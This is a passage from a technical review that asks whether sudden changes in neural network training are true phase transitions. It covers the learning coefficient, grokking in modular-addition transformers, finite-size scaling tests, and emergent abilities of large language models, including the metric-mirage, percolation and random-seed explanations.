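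The two types of transition come from a difference in symmetry. In linear attention, reversing the signs of both the attention pattern and the output weights leaves the result unchanged. This symmetry, like that between the magnet's two directions, lets the pattern grow continuously from zero. Softmax weights are always positive and add up to 1, so they lack this symmetry, and the network starts from uniform attention. As data accumulates, a second minimum with a strong copying pattern appears and eventually becomes the lower of the two.

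For texts of T tokens, the number of sequences needed for copying grows roughly as T·(ln T)² with softmax attention and as T^(3/2) times the square root of the vocabulary size with linear attention. Softmax attention therefore needs fewer sequences for very long texts, but both expressions increase about eightfold from 25 tokens to 100.

Lavie and colleagues tested the predictions with Adam and with Langevin sampling, which adds noise to each training step so that the parameters eventually follow the posterior. For softmax attention, the two methods agreed closely with each other and with the theory, and the transition moved with text length and vocabulary size as predicted. This is good evidence for the transition's location, though the experiments did not measure how its width shrinks. For linear attention, the theory predicts the first transition at about 23 sequences, but Lavie and colleagues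 report it near 100 in their experiments. The theory covers only one layer with one head. An induction head needs a second layer, which might change the type of transition.

### Measuring the coefficient in a language model

Nobody can calculate the learning coefficient of a working language model, but one can estimate it. In *Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers*, Hoogland, Wang and colleagues (2024) estimated it for snapshots of a two-layer transformer with about 3 million parameters. From each snapshot, a program takes random steps that favour low loss and stay close to the starting point. It then multiplies the average rise in loss by a factor that depends on the sampling temperature. A parameter w that raises the loss as w² adds ½ to this product, and one that raises it as w⁴ adds ¼, the same amounts they contribute to c.

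The researchers divided training into five stages by drawing a boundary wherever the estimated curve levelled off. They then looked for other changes in each stage.

| Training steps | Main change |
|---|---|
| 0–900 | Prediction from the current token alone |
| 900–6,500 | Use of position, and common phrases of three or four tokens |
| 6,500–8,500 | Heads that attend to the previous token; the coefficient falls |
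| 8,500–17,000 | Induction heads and in-context learning |
| After 17,000 | None found |

Training runs from other random starts divided into similar stages. A second transformer, trained to solve small regression problems from examples in its input, also went through five stages. Measures of curvature did not clearly show the boundaries between them, perhaps because curvature cannot distinguish a direction in which the loss rises as w⁴ from one that is completely flat.

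These results suggest that the estimate detects real changes inside a network, including some nobody specified in advance. They are much weaker evidence for phase transitions. The stage boundaries depend on how one smooths the curve, the threshold for what counts as level, and the use of the logarithm of training time. Changes also continue across the boundaries, since the heads of the induction circuit begin to work together in the second stage and previous-token attention keeps rising through the fourth. The second model's stage of learning from context lasted from step 1,000 to step 40,000, which is hardly sudden. Hoogland and colleagues did not test whether any change sharpens with network size, and they call the connection with Bayesian learning an analogy. Despite the word "drives" in the title, they leave establishing cause and effect to future work.

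Estimates of the learning coefficient also need to be interpreted with care, because the theory defines the coefficient at a minimum of the loss, and a network in the middle of training is generally not at one. In the polygon experiments, the same kind of estimate gave negative values for some very flat solutions. The true coefficient can't be negative, but the estimates still ranked the solutions correctly.

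The stages in which the coefficient falls are the hardest to reconcile with Bayesian transitions. In the regression transformer, the estimated coefficient fell between steps 40,000 and 320,000 while performance on typical inputs kept improving. If a later solution has both a lower loss and a lower coefficient, then, ignoring the small terms, its free energy is lower at every n. The posterior would have favoured it from the start, so more data cannot explain why it came later. Training must have taken that long to find it. The stages are best treated as a convenient and fairly reproducible way to divide up training, and each needs separate evidence to be called a transition.

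### Why training can end up elsewhere

The posterior covers all solutions, however far apart, and the weight of each depends on how many parameter settings lie near it. Gradient descent starts at one setting and follows the local slope. A solution on the far side of a barrier does not affect that slope, even if it has nearly all of the posterior probability.

Going through 1,000 examples a hundred times also does not make them count as 100,000, so training longer on a fixed data set does not reproduce the sequence of posteriors for growing n. Choosing examples at random in each step adds noise, but this noise differs in size and direction from the noise that Langevin sampling requires. Even Langevin sampling reaches the posterior only if it runs long enough to cross between solutions.

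The solvable cases show how much the outcome can vary.

| Model | Varied | Order parameter | Made large | Solution reached by ordinary training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Polygons, Chen and colleagues | Examples | Share of posterior near each polygon | Only the number of examples | Never moved from pentagon to hexagon |
| Position or meaning, Cui and colleagues | Examples per dimension | Overlaps with teacher and position marker | Dimension and examples together | Either minimum or neither, from random starts |
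| Copying with linear attention, Lavie and colleagues | Training sequences | Strengths of uniform and copying attention | Width, then text length | The favoured one in some runs, which are the ones reported |
| Copying with softmax attention, Lavie and colleagues | Training sequences | Strength of copying attention | Width, then text length | The favoured one in every run |

The last row is a little surprising, because the old solution remains a local minimum near a first-order transition and we might expect it to trap some runs. That minimum is in the free energy over attention patterns, which is calculated by averaging over the weights. Training moves through the weights themselves, and Lavie and colleagues note that it does not follow the slope of this free energy. A free-energy barrier between two patterns therefore need not stop gradient descent, and training may miss the favoured pattern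 even when there is no barrier.

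## Grokking tested as a phase transition

In grokking, a network starts to perform well on new examples long after it has fitted its training examples. Alethea Power and colleagues described it in 2022 in small transformers trained on problems such as modular addition, where the count starts again at 0 after p − 1. With p = 97, for example, 90 + 20 gives 13. The network trains on some of the 97² = 9,409 possible sums and is tested on the rest. It receives each number as an arbitrary symbol, so nothing in the input shows that 21 comes after 20.

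*Exploring Grokking* (2024) shows a typical run at p = 97, with 30% of the sums in the training set. The network got all the training sums right after about 200 steps. Its accuracy on the other sums rose sharply only around step 6,000 and reached 100% at step 9,100. According to Gromov (2023), in *Grokking modular arithmetic*, Power and colleagues also found that networks need a minimum amount of data to generalise.

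People who call grokking a phase transition may therefore mean either the late jump within a run, where training time is the control parameter, or the boundary between amounts of data that eventually lead to generalisation and amounts that never do. Either change could be sharp even if the other were gradual.

### How the network adds

Neel Nanda and colleagues, in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (2023), took apart a one-layer transformer that had learned modular addition. It turns numbers into angles, so that adding numbers becomes adding rotations:

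1. For a few frequencies k, the network represents a by the cosine and sine of the angle 2πka/p, and b by those of 2πkb/p.
2. It multiplies these values together to obtain the cosine and sine of the angle for a + b. A full turn brings an angle back to where it was, which takes care of the clock's restart at 0.
3. It gives each possible answer c a score, the sum of cos(2πk(a + b − c)/p) over the frequencies. The score is highest when c is correct.

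A single frequency barely separates the correct answer from its neighbours. At p = 97 and k = 1, the correct answer scores 1 and its neighbours score 0.998. Frequency 30 gives these neighbours −0.36. It scores the answers 42 away almost as high as the correct one, but frequency 1 gives those −0.91. Together, a handful of frequencies make the correct answer stand out. In networks trained at p = 31 with Adam, *Grokking Can Be Steered* (2026) found that on average 6.7 of the 15 frequencies were enough to recover 95% of the full test accuracy.

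Gromov wrote down explicit weights of this kind for a two-layer network whose hidden units square their summed inputs, and found that gradient descent arrives at similar ones. He also measured how strongly the weights concentrate on a few frequencies during training. This concentration rises slowly from the start, speeds up around the time test accuracy jumps, and keeps rising after accuracy reaches 100%. As in the parity task, the circuit begins to form while test accuracy is still flat. *Grokking Modular Polynomials* (2024) reports the same gradual rise for sums of four numbers.

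Some networks learn the task without such a tidy circuit. Ootani (2026), in *Grokking Is Conditional and Fragile*, studied a transformer with only 11,856 parameters and found no clean circle in how it represents the digits.

### Weight decay, delay and the amount of data

Weight decay shrinks every weight slightly at each step. Once a network has fitted its training sums, the loss hardly changes the weights, but weight decay keeps pushing the network towards solutions that give the same answers with smaller weights. Memorising takes extra weight for every new sum, while the circuit uses the same weights for all of them.

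Grokking doesn't require weight decay, since Gromov observed it under plain gradient descent without regularisation. With regularisation, it came sooner and required less data. Too much regularisation prevents learning altogether. As Ootani increased weight decay, the share of runs that generalised rose from 20% to 90% and then fell to zero.

The delay before generalisation depends on the amount of training data. At p = 113, Nanda and colleagues saw no generalisation within 40,000 epochs (passes through the training set) when they used 10% or 20% of the sums, late generalisation with 30–50%, and immediate generalisation with 60% or more. Changing the scale of the starting weights can also remove the delay, even with the same amount of data. *Grokking vs. Learning* (2025) describes networks trained on 70% of the sums, with their starting weights multiplied by different factors. As the factor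 grew, training changed smoothly from ordinary learning to grokking. This looks like a crossover in the length of the delay, and it occurs well above the minimum amount of data needed to generalise.

The delay makes the data boundary hard to locate. Gromov found that generalisation takes very long near the boundary, so a failed run may have been too short. In *An Exploratory Replica-Overlap Probe of the Grokking Transition*, Opus and Lu (2026) trained 16 networks on each of three fractions of the sums for up to 40,000 epochs. None generalised with 25% of the sums, 11 did with 30%, and all 16 did with 40%. But the first network to succeed at 30% finished generalising only at epoch 31,063, so some of the five that failed might have succeeded with more time. Each fraction also had its own data split, which may have affected the counts.

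Single runs are weak evidence. When Ootani changed the number of processor threads, which alters only how the computer rounds its sums, 49 of 300 runs switched between success and failure, but the overall success rate did not detectably change.

### Four explanations

The first explanation is that a memorising circuit and a generalising circuit compete. Varma and colleagues proposed in 2023 that the generalising circuit is slower to learn but more efficient, meaning that it needs smaller weights to produce equally confident answers. The memorising circuit needs larger weights with every new example and the generalising circuit doesn't, so there is a critical amount of data above which the generalising circuit is more efficient. This resembles the Bayesian comparison between a simple and a complex solution, with the size of the weights in place of the learning coefficient. It predicts a boundary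 in the amount of data but doesn't by itself imply that the boundary sharpens as p grows.

Other researchers attribute the delay to a change from lazy learning to feature learning. In the lazy stage, the hidden weights stay close to their random starting values, and the network memorises the training sums mostly by learning how to combine the features those weights already provide. Mohamadi and colleagues proved in *Why Do You Grok?* (2024) that methods with fixed features like these need a constant fraction of all sums to learn modular addition, because they treat the numbers as interchangeable symbols. The network generalises from less data only after its features have changed. This account predicts that the delay depends on the size of the starting weights, which the experiments confirm. However, when Mohamadi and colleagues removed the delay by changing that size, the network took longer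 to generalise, and the gap closed because memorisation slowed down even more.

*Grokking as a First Order Phase Transition in Two Layer Networks* (Rubin, Seroussi and Ringel, 2023) starts from a mean-field theory, in which each part of the network responds only to an average over the others, as in the Curie–Weiss magnet. The paper compares the state after grokking to the mixed phase at a first-order transition, where two phases coexist, like ice and water. If the comparison is right, runs near the boundary should fall into two separate groups, and a metastable state could explain the delay before grokking.

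The fourth explanation compares the memorising network to glass, a liquid that cooled too fast to crystallise and still rearranges itself very slowly. Zhang and colleagues argued in 2025 that grokking is this kind of relaxation, not a phase transition. If so, waiting times should be long and variable, and there should be no boundary that sharpens with size. Opus and Lu tried to test a related idea from the physics of spin glasses by measuring how similar the weights of independently trained networks are. Before comparing two networks, their program had to reorder the hidden units of one to match the other. It reordered the weights but not the biases, which changed what the network computed, so they reported no conclusion.

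These accounts are partly compatible. A change from lazy to feature learning could explain the delay within a run, and circuit efficiency could explain how much data a network needs. The first-order theory and the glass account conflict more directly, and experiments at several sizes could help decide between them.

### Bi and colleagues' experiment

Bi, Zhang and colleagues applied the physicists' tests to the data boundary in *Grokking as a Falsifiable Finite-Size Transition* (March 2026). Their control parameter is the fraction f of all sums that is in the training set, and their measure of size is p. In every run, they trained the same small transformer, with two layers and a width of 128, for up to 40,000 steps. A coarse grid covered 13 primes from 53 to 251 and ten fractions from 0.15 to 0.80. A denser grid covered six primes from 149 to 397 and eleven fractions from 0.36 to 0.46. They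 used 50 random starts for every combination, for a total of 9,800 runs for addition alone.

For the order parameter, they gave each trained network sums that it had not seen and recorded the activity of its last hidden layer. They then computed

m = ln(variation along the five strongest directions / variation along all the others).

The value of m is 0 when the five strongest directions account for half of the variation and about 2.2 when they account for 90%. A network organised around a few frequencies should have a high m. The values of m were averaged over the end of each run.

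As p grew, the curve of m against f became visibly steeper. The Binder cumulants, calculated over the 50 runs, crossed near f = 0.39 on the coarse grid and near 0.418 on the dense one. Within each grid, the crossing did not drift significantly with p. Differences between runs peaked near the boundary, and the peak grew with p. A power law fitted this growth better than a formula with the levelling off expected in a crossover. The power law's AIC, a score that compares how well formulas fit, was better by 11.4 on the coarse grid and 16.8 on the dense one.

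Bi and colleagues conclude that the boundary behaves like a phase transition, but they leave open whether it is continuous or first-order. On the coarse grid, the lowest value of the Binder cumulant extrapolated to about zero for large p, which suggests a continuous transition. On the dense grid it extrapolated to −0.67, and a negative minimum is often a sign of a first-order transition. But if two phases coexisted, the runs should have separated into two groups, and they did not. A few outlying runs could also make the cumulant negative. For example, if 45 runs had an m near zero and five shared a much larger value, the cumulant would be about −2.3.

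### How much the experiment shows

Unlike most work on grokking, the experiment specifies a size and an order parameter, and Bi and colleagues state which results would have counted against a transition. The steepening of the curves is direct evidence of sharpening over the sizes they tested. The case for a transition in the large-size limit is weaker than one might infer from an AIC difference of 16.8.

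Both formulas have two adjustable parameters, so the AIC difference depends only on their squared errors and the number of data points. If each prime contributes one peak, the dense grid has six points, and a difference of 16.8 means that the squared error of the levelling-off formula is about 16 times that of the other formula. On the coarse grid, with 13 points, the ratio is about 2.4. The levelling-off formula is a constant times (1 − e^(−bp)), so it can never grow faster than in proportion to p. If the real peak grows faster than that at first and levels off later, the formula will fit badly even though the change is a crossover. Bi and colleagues acknowledge that they tested only one simple alternative.

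The growing peak also has a different meaning from the one in a magnet. Near the magnet's critical point, the variance of m shrinks as the number of atoms N grows, while N times the variance diverges. Bi and colleagues multiply the variance by the number of runs, which is always 50, so the variance itself grows in their data. The variance of an order parameter limited to values between 0 and 1 could not keep growing, but their order parameter is the logarithm of a ratio and has no such limit. Its variance could increase simply because networks that have learned the task become more concentrated on a few directions at larger p, which would widen the gap between successful and unsuccessful runs.

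The crossings also depend on a convention. The transformer's m is set to zero where the five strongest directions account for half of the variation, whereas symmetry determines the zero point of the magnet's m. This choice affects the Binder cumulant, which changes when a constant is added to m. For normally distributed values with a standard deviation of 1, the cumulant is 0.17 if their mean is 1 and 0.43 if their mean is 2. Bi and colleagues argue that curves for an asymmetric quantity can still cross at a transition. This is true if the quantity follows the usual scaling law, but the law doesn't allow an arbitrary constant to be added. Using three directions instead of five gave consistent crossings, while using ten weakened the result at large p.

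The coarse grid has no fractions between 0.35 and 0.40 or between 0.40 and 0.50, so a shift from 0.39 to 0.418 is not surprising. An appendix gives 0.411 for addition on the coarse grid, from an earlier analysis that selected the crossings differently. All 50 runs for a given p and f shared one data split, so they measure the effect of the random start but not the effect of the choice of training sums.

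Finally, p varies only from 53 to 397, a factor of 7.5, which is less than the range of sizes that gave misleading exponents for random satisfiability. Estimates of the exponent 1/ν, which describes how fast the boundary narrows, ranged from 0.5 to 3.0. Over this range of p, an exponent of 0.5 would make the boundary about 2.7 times narrower, and an exponent of 3.0 would make it about 420 times narrower.

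### A boundary that may move towards zero

Gu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) give a reason to doubt that there is a fixed boundary near 0.4 in *Mapping the Solution-Set Structure of Grokking on Latin Squares*. They studied the smallest-weight solutions that fit the training sums by a set margin, an idealisation of where long training with weight decay ends up. They proved that when the training set is any fixed fraction of the sums, however small, the accuracy of even the worst such solution approaches 100% as p grows.

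The proof counts wrong solutions, much like the count of wrong students for the binary perceptron. A circuit with about ln p frequencies can add correctly with small weights, so every smallest-weight solution must have weights at least as small overall. The number of essentially different networks with weights this small that are still wrong on a fixed share of the p² sums grows more slowly than any exponential in p². The chance that any given one of them agrees with all the training sums shrinks exponentially in p², so for large p almost surely none of them does.

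A table filled in at random has no such simple rule. Gu and colleagues proved that if the table is a random Latin square, in which each symbol appears once in every row and column, no method can predict any fixed share of the missing entries for large p. In their experiments at p = 97, all 30 networks trained on addition with scrambled labels generalised, while the 24 trained on irregular Latin squares stayed below 0.14% accuracy.

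The theorem applies to networks whose number of hidden units grows as p², and training may not find the solutions it describes. But the measured boundary moved in the predicted direction, falling from 33% of the sums at p = 47 to 20% at p = 211, even as the number of examples rose from about 730 to about 8,900. Gromov had also found that the critical fraction falls as p grows.

| Source | p | Result |
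|---|---|---|
| *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* | 113 | No generalisation at 20%, delayed at 30–50% |
| *Exploring Grokking* | 97 | Delayed generalisation at 30% |
| Opus and Lu | 113 | 0 of 16 runs at 25%, 11 at 30%, 16 at 40% |
| Gu and colleagues | 47 to 211 | Boundary falls from 33% to 20% |
| Bi and colleagues | 53 to 397 | Crossings of the Binder cumulant at 39–42% |

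The last row comes from the internal measure m, so those networks may begin to generalise at a lower fraction. The limit of 40,000 training steps may also matter. At f = 0.4, it allows more than 13,000 passes through the training set at p = 53 but only about 320 at p = 397. If larger problems need more steps, a fixed limit could hide a fall in the boundary. It could also produce an apparent boundary where relaxation is too slow to finish within the limit, so the experiment doesn't rule out the glass account. A moving boundary can still be sharp, as with Hamilton circuits, but none of these experiments has measured the boundary's width relative to its position while increasing both network size and training time with p.

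### Renormalising a network

In *Scaling and Renormalization in Neural Networks* (October 2026), Chen, Wang and colleagues used training time as the control parameter instead. Their order parameter was the sum of the squared weights. They trained a two-layer network with 500 hidden units on half of all sums at p = 97. All 30 runs, each with its own random start and data split, reached 99% test accuracy between epochs 170 and 182.

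Renormalisation is a method from physics that merges neighbouring parts of a system into blocks and calculates how the interactions between blocks differ from those between the original parts. Near a critical point, how fast small differences grow under this step determines the critical exponents. Hidden units have no natural neighbours, so Chen and colleagues first arranged them in a line, with strongly interacting units close together. They then merged the units in pairs, described the interactions before and after by two averages, and fitted a linear rule that turns the old averages into the new ones. The rule gave five exponents, all within 10% of direct measurements.

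The agreement is less impressive than it sounds. All five exponents come from two numbers, so they are not independent predictions. The fit used 65 combinations of epoch and weight decay but gave nearly all the weight to about nine of them. Three of the direct measurements come from different stretches of training, each covering only a threefold range of distances from the supposed critical point. Chen and colleagues placed the critical epoch at 145, where test accuracy rises fastest, but the differences between runs peaked well before that, at epoch 118.

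Chen and colleagues' comparison of seven values of p is more relevant. With each doubling of p, the time taken to reach 50% accuracy varied about 39% less between runs, relative to the average time. After rescaling, the accuracy curves for different p coincided. This is evidence that the late jump itself becomes sharper. But a larger p also means more training examples, so chance differences between data sets would average out even without a critical point. Chen and colleagues note that trained networks are not samples from an equilibrium state and call their theory an effective description.

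A third option is to measure size by the network's number of parameters. *Grokking as Dimensional Phase Transition in Neural Networks* (2026) tracks how the biggest bursts of large weight updates grow with this number. The growth exponent rises gradually, from about 0.90 before grokking to 1.20 after. *Dimensional Criticality at Grokking Across MLPs and Transformers* (2026) also applies this analysis to XOR, a task with only four possible inputs and no separate test set, so the measure can't be specific to delayed generalisation.

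Neither these studies nor the renormalisation preprint replicates Bi and colleagues' result. Chen and colleagues kept the training fraction at 50%, above every boundary in the table, and tracked networks during training. An abrupt jump during training is compatible with a data boundary that is sharp, gradual or moving towards zero.

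## Abilities that appear as language models grow

Researchers can train a small network on modular addition hundreds of times, but a large language model costs so much that its developer usually trains each size only once. When researchers compared the sizes available in the early 2020s, some skills seemed to appear only in models above a certain size.

In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) collected dozens of examples of emergent abilities. They call an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it, so that extrapolating from the smaller ones would not have predicted it. In many of their examples, the prompt (the text that the model continues) contains a few solved problems, and the model has to solve a new one without further training. Scores stay close to random guessing over a range of model sizes and then rise well above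 it in larger models.

The models are now several generations old. They belong to OpenAI's GPT-3 family, Google's LaMDA and PaLM, and DeepMind's Gopher and Chinchilla.

| Ability | First model to show it (parameters) | Next smaller model in the family | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adding and subtracting three-digit numbers | GPT-3, 13 billion | 6.7 billion | 1.9 |
| Adding and subtracting four- and five-digit numbers | GPT-3, 175 billion | 13 billion | 13 |
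| Gaining from written-out steps in maths word problems | LaMDA, 68 billion | 29 billion | 2.3 |
| Answering multiple-choice exam questions (MMLU) | Chinchilla, 70 billion | 7.1 billion | 10 |
| Answering questions truthfully (TruthfulQA) | Gopher, 280 billion | 7.1 billion | 39 |
| Telling whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences | PaLM, 540 billion | 62 billion | 9 |

The last column shows how uncertain the location of each change is. Gopher's truthfulness, for example, could have jumped at one point between 7.1 and 280 billion parameters or risen steadily across that range.

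The size at which an ability appears also depends on the model family. On 14 tasks, PaLM beat random guessing with 62 billion parameters, while LaMDA with 137 billion and GPT-3 with 175 billion did not. Wei and colleagues suggest that better training data and differences in design may explain this. Training on written instructions at first improved only models with at least 68 billion parameters, but other researchers soon got the same benefit at 11 billion with a different design.

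Wei and colleagues also call this kind of change a phase transition. They cite Huberman and Hogg's 1987 paper and describe a dramatic change in overall behaviour that one would not have foreseen from smaller systems. They keep that paper's practical warning about small prototypes but don't mention that the transition in Huberman and Hogg's model became sharper as the tree got deeper. Wei and colleagues put the model's size, or the training computation that grows with it, on the horizontal axis. Size is then the control parameter, so some other quantity would have to become large for the transition to sharpen, such as the length of the answer or the number of facts in the training data. Their plots don't vary any such quantity.

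### How scoring can produce a jump

In *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023), Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo offered a simpler explanation for many of the jumps. Many tests use exact match, which gives credit only if every token of the answer is right. If a model gets each token right with probability q, independently of the others, it gets an answer of L tokens right with probability q^L.

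| Accuracy per token | Average number of wrong tokens out of 20 | Perfect 5-token answers | Perfect 20-token answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 4 | 33% | 1% |
| 0.90 | 2 | 59% | 12% |
| 0.95 | 1 | 77% | 36% |
| 0.99 | 0.2 | 95% | 82% |

Measured by the number of wrong tokens, the model improves steadily down the table, but measured by perfect 20-token answers, it goes from rarely succeeding to usually succeeding.

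To connect this with size, Schaeffer and his co-authors assume that the loss per token falls as a power of the number of parameters N. The share of perfect answers is then

exp(−L·(c/N)^a),

where c and a are constants. This formula fits one of the best-known jumps surprisingly well. Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell (2025), in *Large Language Models and Emergence*, repeat the figures for three-digit addition: 1% correct with about six billion parameters, 8% with 13 billion and 80% with 175 billion. These sizes match GPT-3 models, the smallest of which has 6.7 billion parameters. With a = 0.92, and c chosen to give 1% at that size, the formula gives 8% and 80% at the other two. Two adjustable constants and three measurements make a weak test, but the figures are clearly compatible with smooth improvement in each digit. The improvement is still fast. Each doubling of size cuts the loss per digit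 almost in half, whereas it usually lowers a language model's overall loss by only a few per cent.

At this value of a, raising exact-match accuracy from 10% to 90% takes a 29-fold increase in model size, whether the answer has 3 tokens or 300. Longer answers only shift the rise to larger models. The rise then looks more sudden because more of the tested models lie on the flat part of the curve. Exact match therefore produces a crossover in this mathematical model, however long the answers get.

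Schaeffer and colleagues tested their explanation on four models of the GPT-3 family, from 350 million to 175 billion parameters, which multiplied two-digit numbers and added four-digit numbers. They kept the models' answers and changed only how they scored them. When only exact matches counted, performance on answers of four or five digits jumped sharply as the models grew. It improved smoothly when they used token edit distance, which counts the insertions, deletions and replacements needed to correct an answer. They also generated more test questions, because a model that gets one question in a thousand right has a 90% chance of scoring zero on a test of 100. On the larger tests, every model did better than chance.

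"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" also examined BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tasks. At most five of its 39 preferred scores showed any sign of emergence. More than 92% of the cases of emergence that Wei had labelled by hand came from two scores: exact match and the multiple-choice grade, which is 1 if the correct option gets the highest probability and 0 otherwise. This percentage would be easier to interpret if the share of all tasks that use those two scores were also given.

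Retesting the same models gives better evidence. LaMDA's jumps under the multiple-choice grade disappeared under the Brier score, which adds up the squared differences between the model's probabilities and the correct ones. Suppose a model raises its probability for the correct one of four options from 24% to 26% and splits the rest equally among the others. The grade jumps from 0 to 1 because the correct option is now the most probable, while the Brier score improves only from 0.77 to 0.73.

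Schaeffer and his co-authors also created jumps on purpose. They trained small networks to compress and reconstruct photographs, and the average error fell smoothly as the networks grew. When they instead counted the reconstructions with an error below a fixed cutoff, the ability seemed to appear suddenly.

Schaeffer told Stanford's institute for human-centred AI that the mirage of emergent abilities exists only because of the choice of metric. "Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?", which he co-wrote, concludes more narrowly that some of the claimed abilities appear to be mirages, and it explicitly does not deny that language models can have emergent abilities. The experiments support only this narrower conclusion, especially since Schaeffer and his co-authors had no access to PaLM, Gopher or Chinchilla.

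### Jumps that survive a smoother score

The argument has continued since then. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) still describes the suddenness of emergent abilities as contested.

Wei and colleagues had already found that on six BIG-Bench tasks, LaMDA's loss, a smoother score than accuracy, fell as the model grew even while its accuracy stayed near chance. This fits the metric explanation. But on the three multiple-choice tasks of the six, the loss fell for wrong answers as well as right ones, because larger models gave less extreme probabilities. The two losses diverged only at the size where accuracy rose. A smooth score can therefore improve for reasons that have little to do with the ability. Wei and colleagues also found jumps under BLEU and ROUGE, scores that give partial credit for overlapping words. Schaeffer and his co-authors replied with simulations in which these scores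 also change sharply when the error per token changes slightly.

The loss averaged over many tokens follows a power law, but in *A Percolation Model of Emergence*, Lubana, Kawaguchi and colleagues (2025) object to the assumption that the loss on each token does too. Losses on individual tokens can behave very differently and still average to a power law, much as sharp transitions for single features add up to a smooth error curve in Nguyen's model.

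*Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) compares models by their loss on the training text instead of their size. It tests them throughout training on MMLU and C-Eval, a similar exam in Chinese. Performance begins to improve once the loss falls below a certain value, on all three measures used: accuracy, the probability of the correct option and the Brier score. The paper therefore redefines an emergent ability as one that models with a lower loss have and models with a higher loss lack. Wei and colleagues had plotted performance against perplexity, the exponential of the loss on a text, but in their models perplexity tracked computation too closely to separate the effects of the two.

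A loss threshold allows comparisons between models that differ in size and amount of training, but it's an awkward control parameter because developers can't set the loss directly, and two models with the same average loss may be good at different things. The bend in the Brier score shows that the models' probabilities began to improve at that point, so exact scoring did not create the change. But such a bend can still be a crossover, as in the magnet with a fixed field.

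*Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* reports that several continuous measures of a model's output, including word length and vocabulary, change abruptly at the same time. The change is therefore unlikely to be an artefact of one particular score, but this result doesn't show sharpening.

Exact match can also be the right score. A program with one wrong token may not run, and an account number with one wrong digit is useless. Schaeffer and colleagues accept that the best metric depends on what people want. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) similarly argues that the question is partly whether a score reflects mastery of the task. For someone who needs perfect 20-token answers, a model that is right 82% of the time is far more useful than one that is right 12% of the time, even if accuracy per token rose smoothly from 0.90 to 0.99 between the two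 models.

### Percolation in an artificial language

Lubana and colleagues call an ability emergent only when performance on several tasks improves abruptly at the same time, as the model learns a regularity in the data that those tasks depend on. To control the regularities, they invented a language with a simple grammar, 900 entities (such as "man" or "telephone") and 18,000 properties (such as "tall" or "walk"). Entities and properties belong to ten separate classes, and each entity is linked to a random 15% of the properties in its class.

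They trained a small transformer on this language. Producing sentences made up 80% of the training, putting scrambled sentences in order 10%, and writing sentences that contain given words 10%. Sentences rarely repeated, so the number of training steps measures the amount of data.

The network learned the grammar within about 100 steps. Around step 1,000, it suddenly began to combine subjects, verbs and objects correctly, and soon afterwards it improved at the other two tasks. The loss dropped at the same time, so the change can't be due to how the tasks were scored. The network took much longer to learn to match entities with descriptive properties. Its accuracy stayed only slightly above the 10% expected from guessing among ten classes until about step 10,000, then eventually rose to 30–35%. Lubana and colleagues calculate that remembering the pairs it had seen would give at most 20%, so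 the network must have inferred that other pairs were valid.

Their explanation treats the training data as a bipartite graph, with entities as one kind of node and properties as the other. Each link joins an entity to a property that it has occurred with. Suppose the network has seen "man" with "walk" and "stoic", but "lawyer" only with "stoic". The path from "lawyer" to "stoic" to "man" to "walk" suggests that a lawyer can walk. No path leads from "lawyer" to "ring" if only telephones ring. With few links, the graph consists of small pieces and supports few such inferences. As links are added, a giant piece forms, as in the random graphs of Erdős and Rényi, a change that physicists call percolation.

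The threshold follows from the same reasoning as for a branching process. Let E be the number of entities, K the number of properties and p the probability of each link. An entity is linked to pK properties on average, and each of these is linked to about pE entities. Every round trip therefore multiplies the number of entities reached by p²EK. Growth begins when this equals 1, so

p_c = 1/√(EK),

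which amounts to √(EK) links. A class with 90 entities and 1,800 properties reaches the threshold with about 400 links out of 162,000 possible pairs.

If training presents new links at a steady rate, the number of steps before the change should grow as √K, where K is the number of properties, so quadrupling K should double it. Lubana and colleagues trained networks on languages with different numbers of properties and divided the number of steps by √K. The points at which the networks began to generalise then lined up, both for accuracy on descriptive properties and for the probability given to valid ones. The number of steps before the networks learned to unscramble descriptive sentences grew as K^(3/2), an exponent the researchers don't explain, so quadrupling K multiplied it by eight.

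The theory correctly predicts the square-root shift, and few theories of emergent abilities make such a specific prediction. It fits the absolute numbers less well. All ten classes together need only about 4,000 links, and with a fresh batch of sentences at every step, training would probably reveal that many long before step 10,000. Either the network has to see a pair many times before it treats the two as linked, or something besides connectivity causes the delay.

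Unlike most studies of emergent abilities, this one varies a quantity that can serve as the system's size. As K and E grow, the transition in the graph sharpens, but the experiments don't show the same sharpening in the network. Lubana and colleagues report that the learning curves keep a very similar shape as K grows. If whole curves coincide after division by √K, the change widens in proportion to its position, so it doesn't become relatively sharper. The results support the law for where the change occurs, but leave open whether the transformer itself has a percolation transition.

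### Success and failure across random seeds

Most plots of emergent abilities show one model at each size. Training the same model again with a different random seed, the number that determines the starting weights and the order of the examples, might give a different result. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) trained small transformers with hundreds of seeds at each size to measure how much the results varied.

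The main task was addition. The models trained on numbers of up to 35 digits and were tested on 40-digit numbers. They wrote the answer backwards, with hints that marked the position of each digit. At many model sizes, some models added the longer numbers well, others mostly failed, and few were in between.

This split can make gradual progress look like a jump. Suppose that successful runs score 85% and failed ones 5%. If the chance of success rises from 45% to 55%, the average score rises only from 41% to 49%, but the most common score jumps from 5% to 85%. Or suppose that a developer trains one model at each of five increasing sizes, with success chances of 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% and 90%. There is a 57% chance that the smaller models all fail and the larger ones all succeed, and the size at which the switch happens depends partly on luck. In most other cases, the scores go up and down as size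 increases.

Zhao and colleagues found that as models became wider or deeper, the most common score jumped, while the average score, the share of successful runs and the scores of successful runs mostly changed gradually. They could make the same task look either emergent or smooth by choosing the random seed. The split between successful and failed runs also appeared when they used a continuous score, the loss on the worst token of each answer averaged over all answers, so the use of a discontinuous metric doesn't explain it.

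One change was abrupt, from no successful seeds at the smallest sizes to some. Successful runs first appeared at three layers, or at two attention heads per layer, well below the size at which most runs succeeded. Single-layer models failed at every width, although they added numbers of the trained lengths perfectly. Zhao and colleagues interpret the threshold as the minimum capacity for the task. This is plausible, but layers and heads come in whole numbers, so a change between two and three layers can't be any narrower. Testing whether the change sharpens would require harder versions of the task with a much larger minimum.

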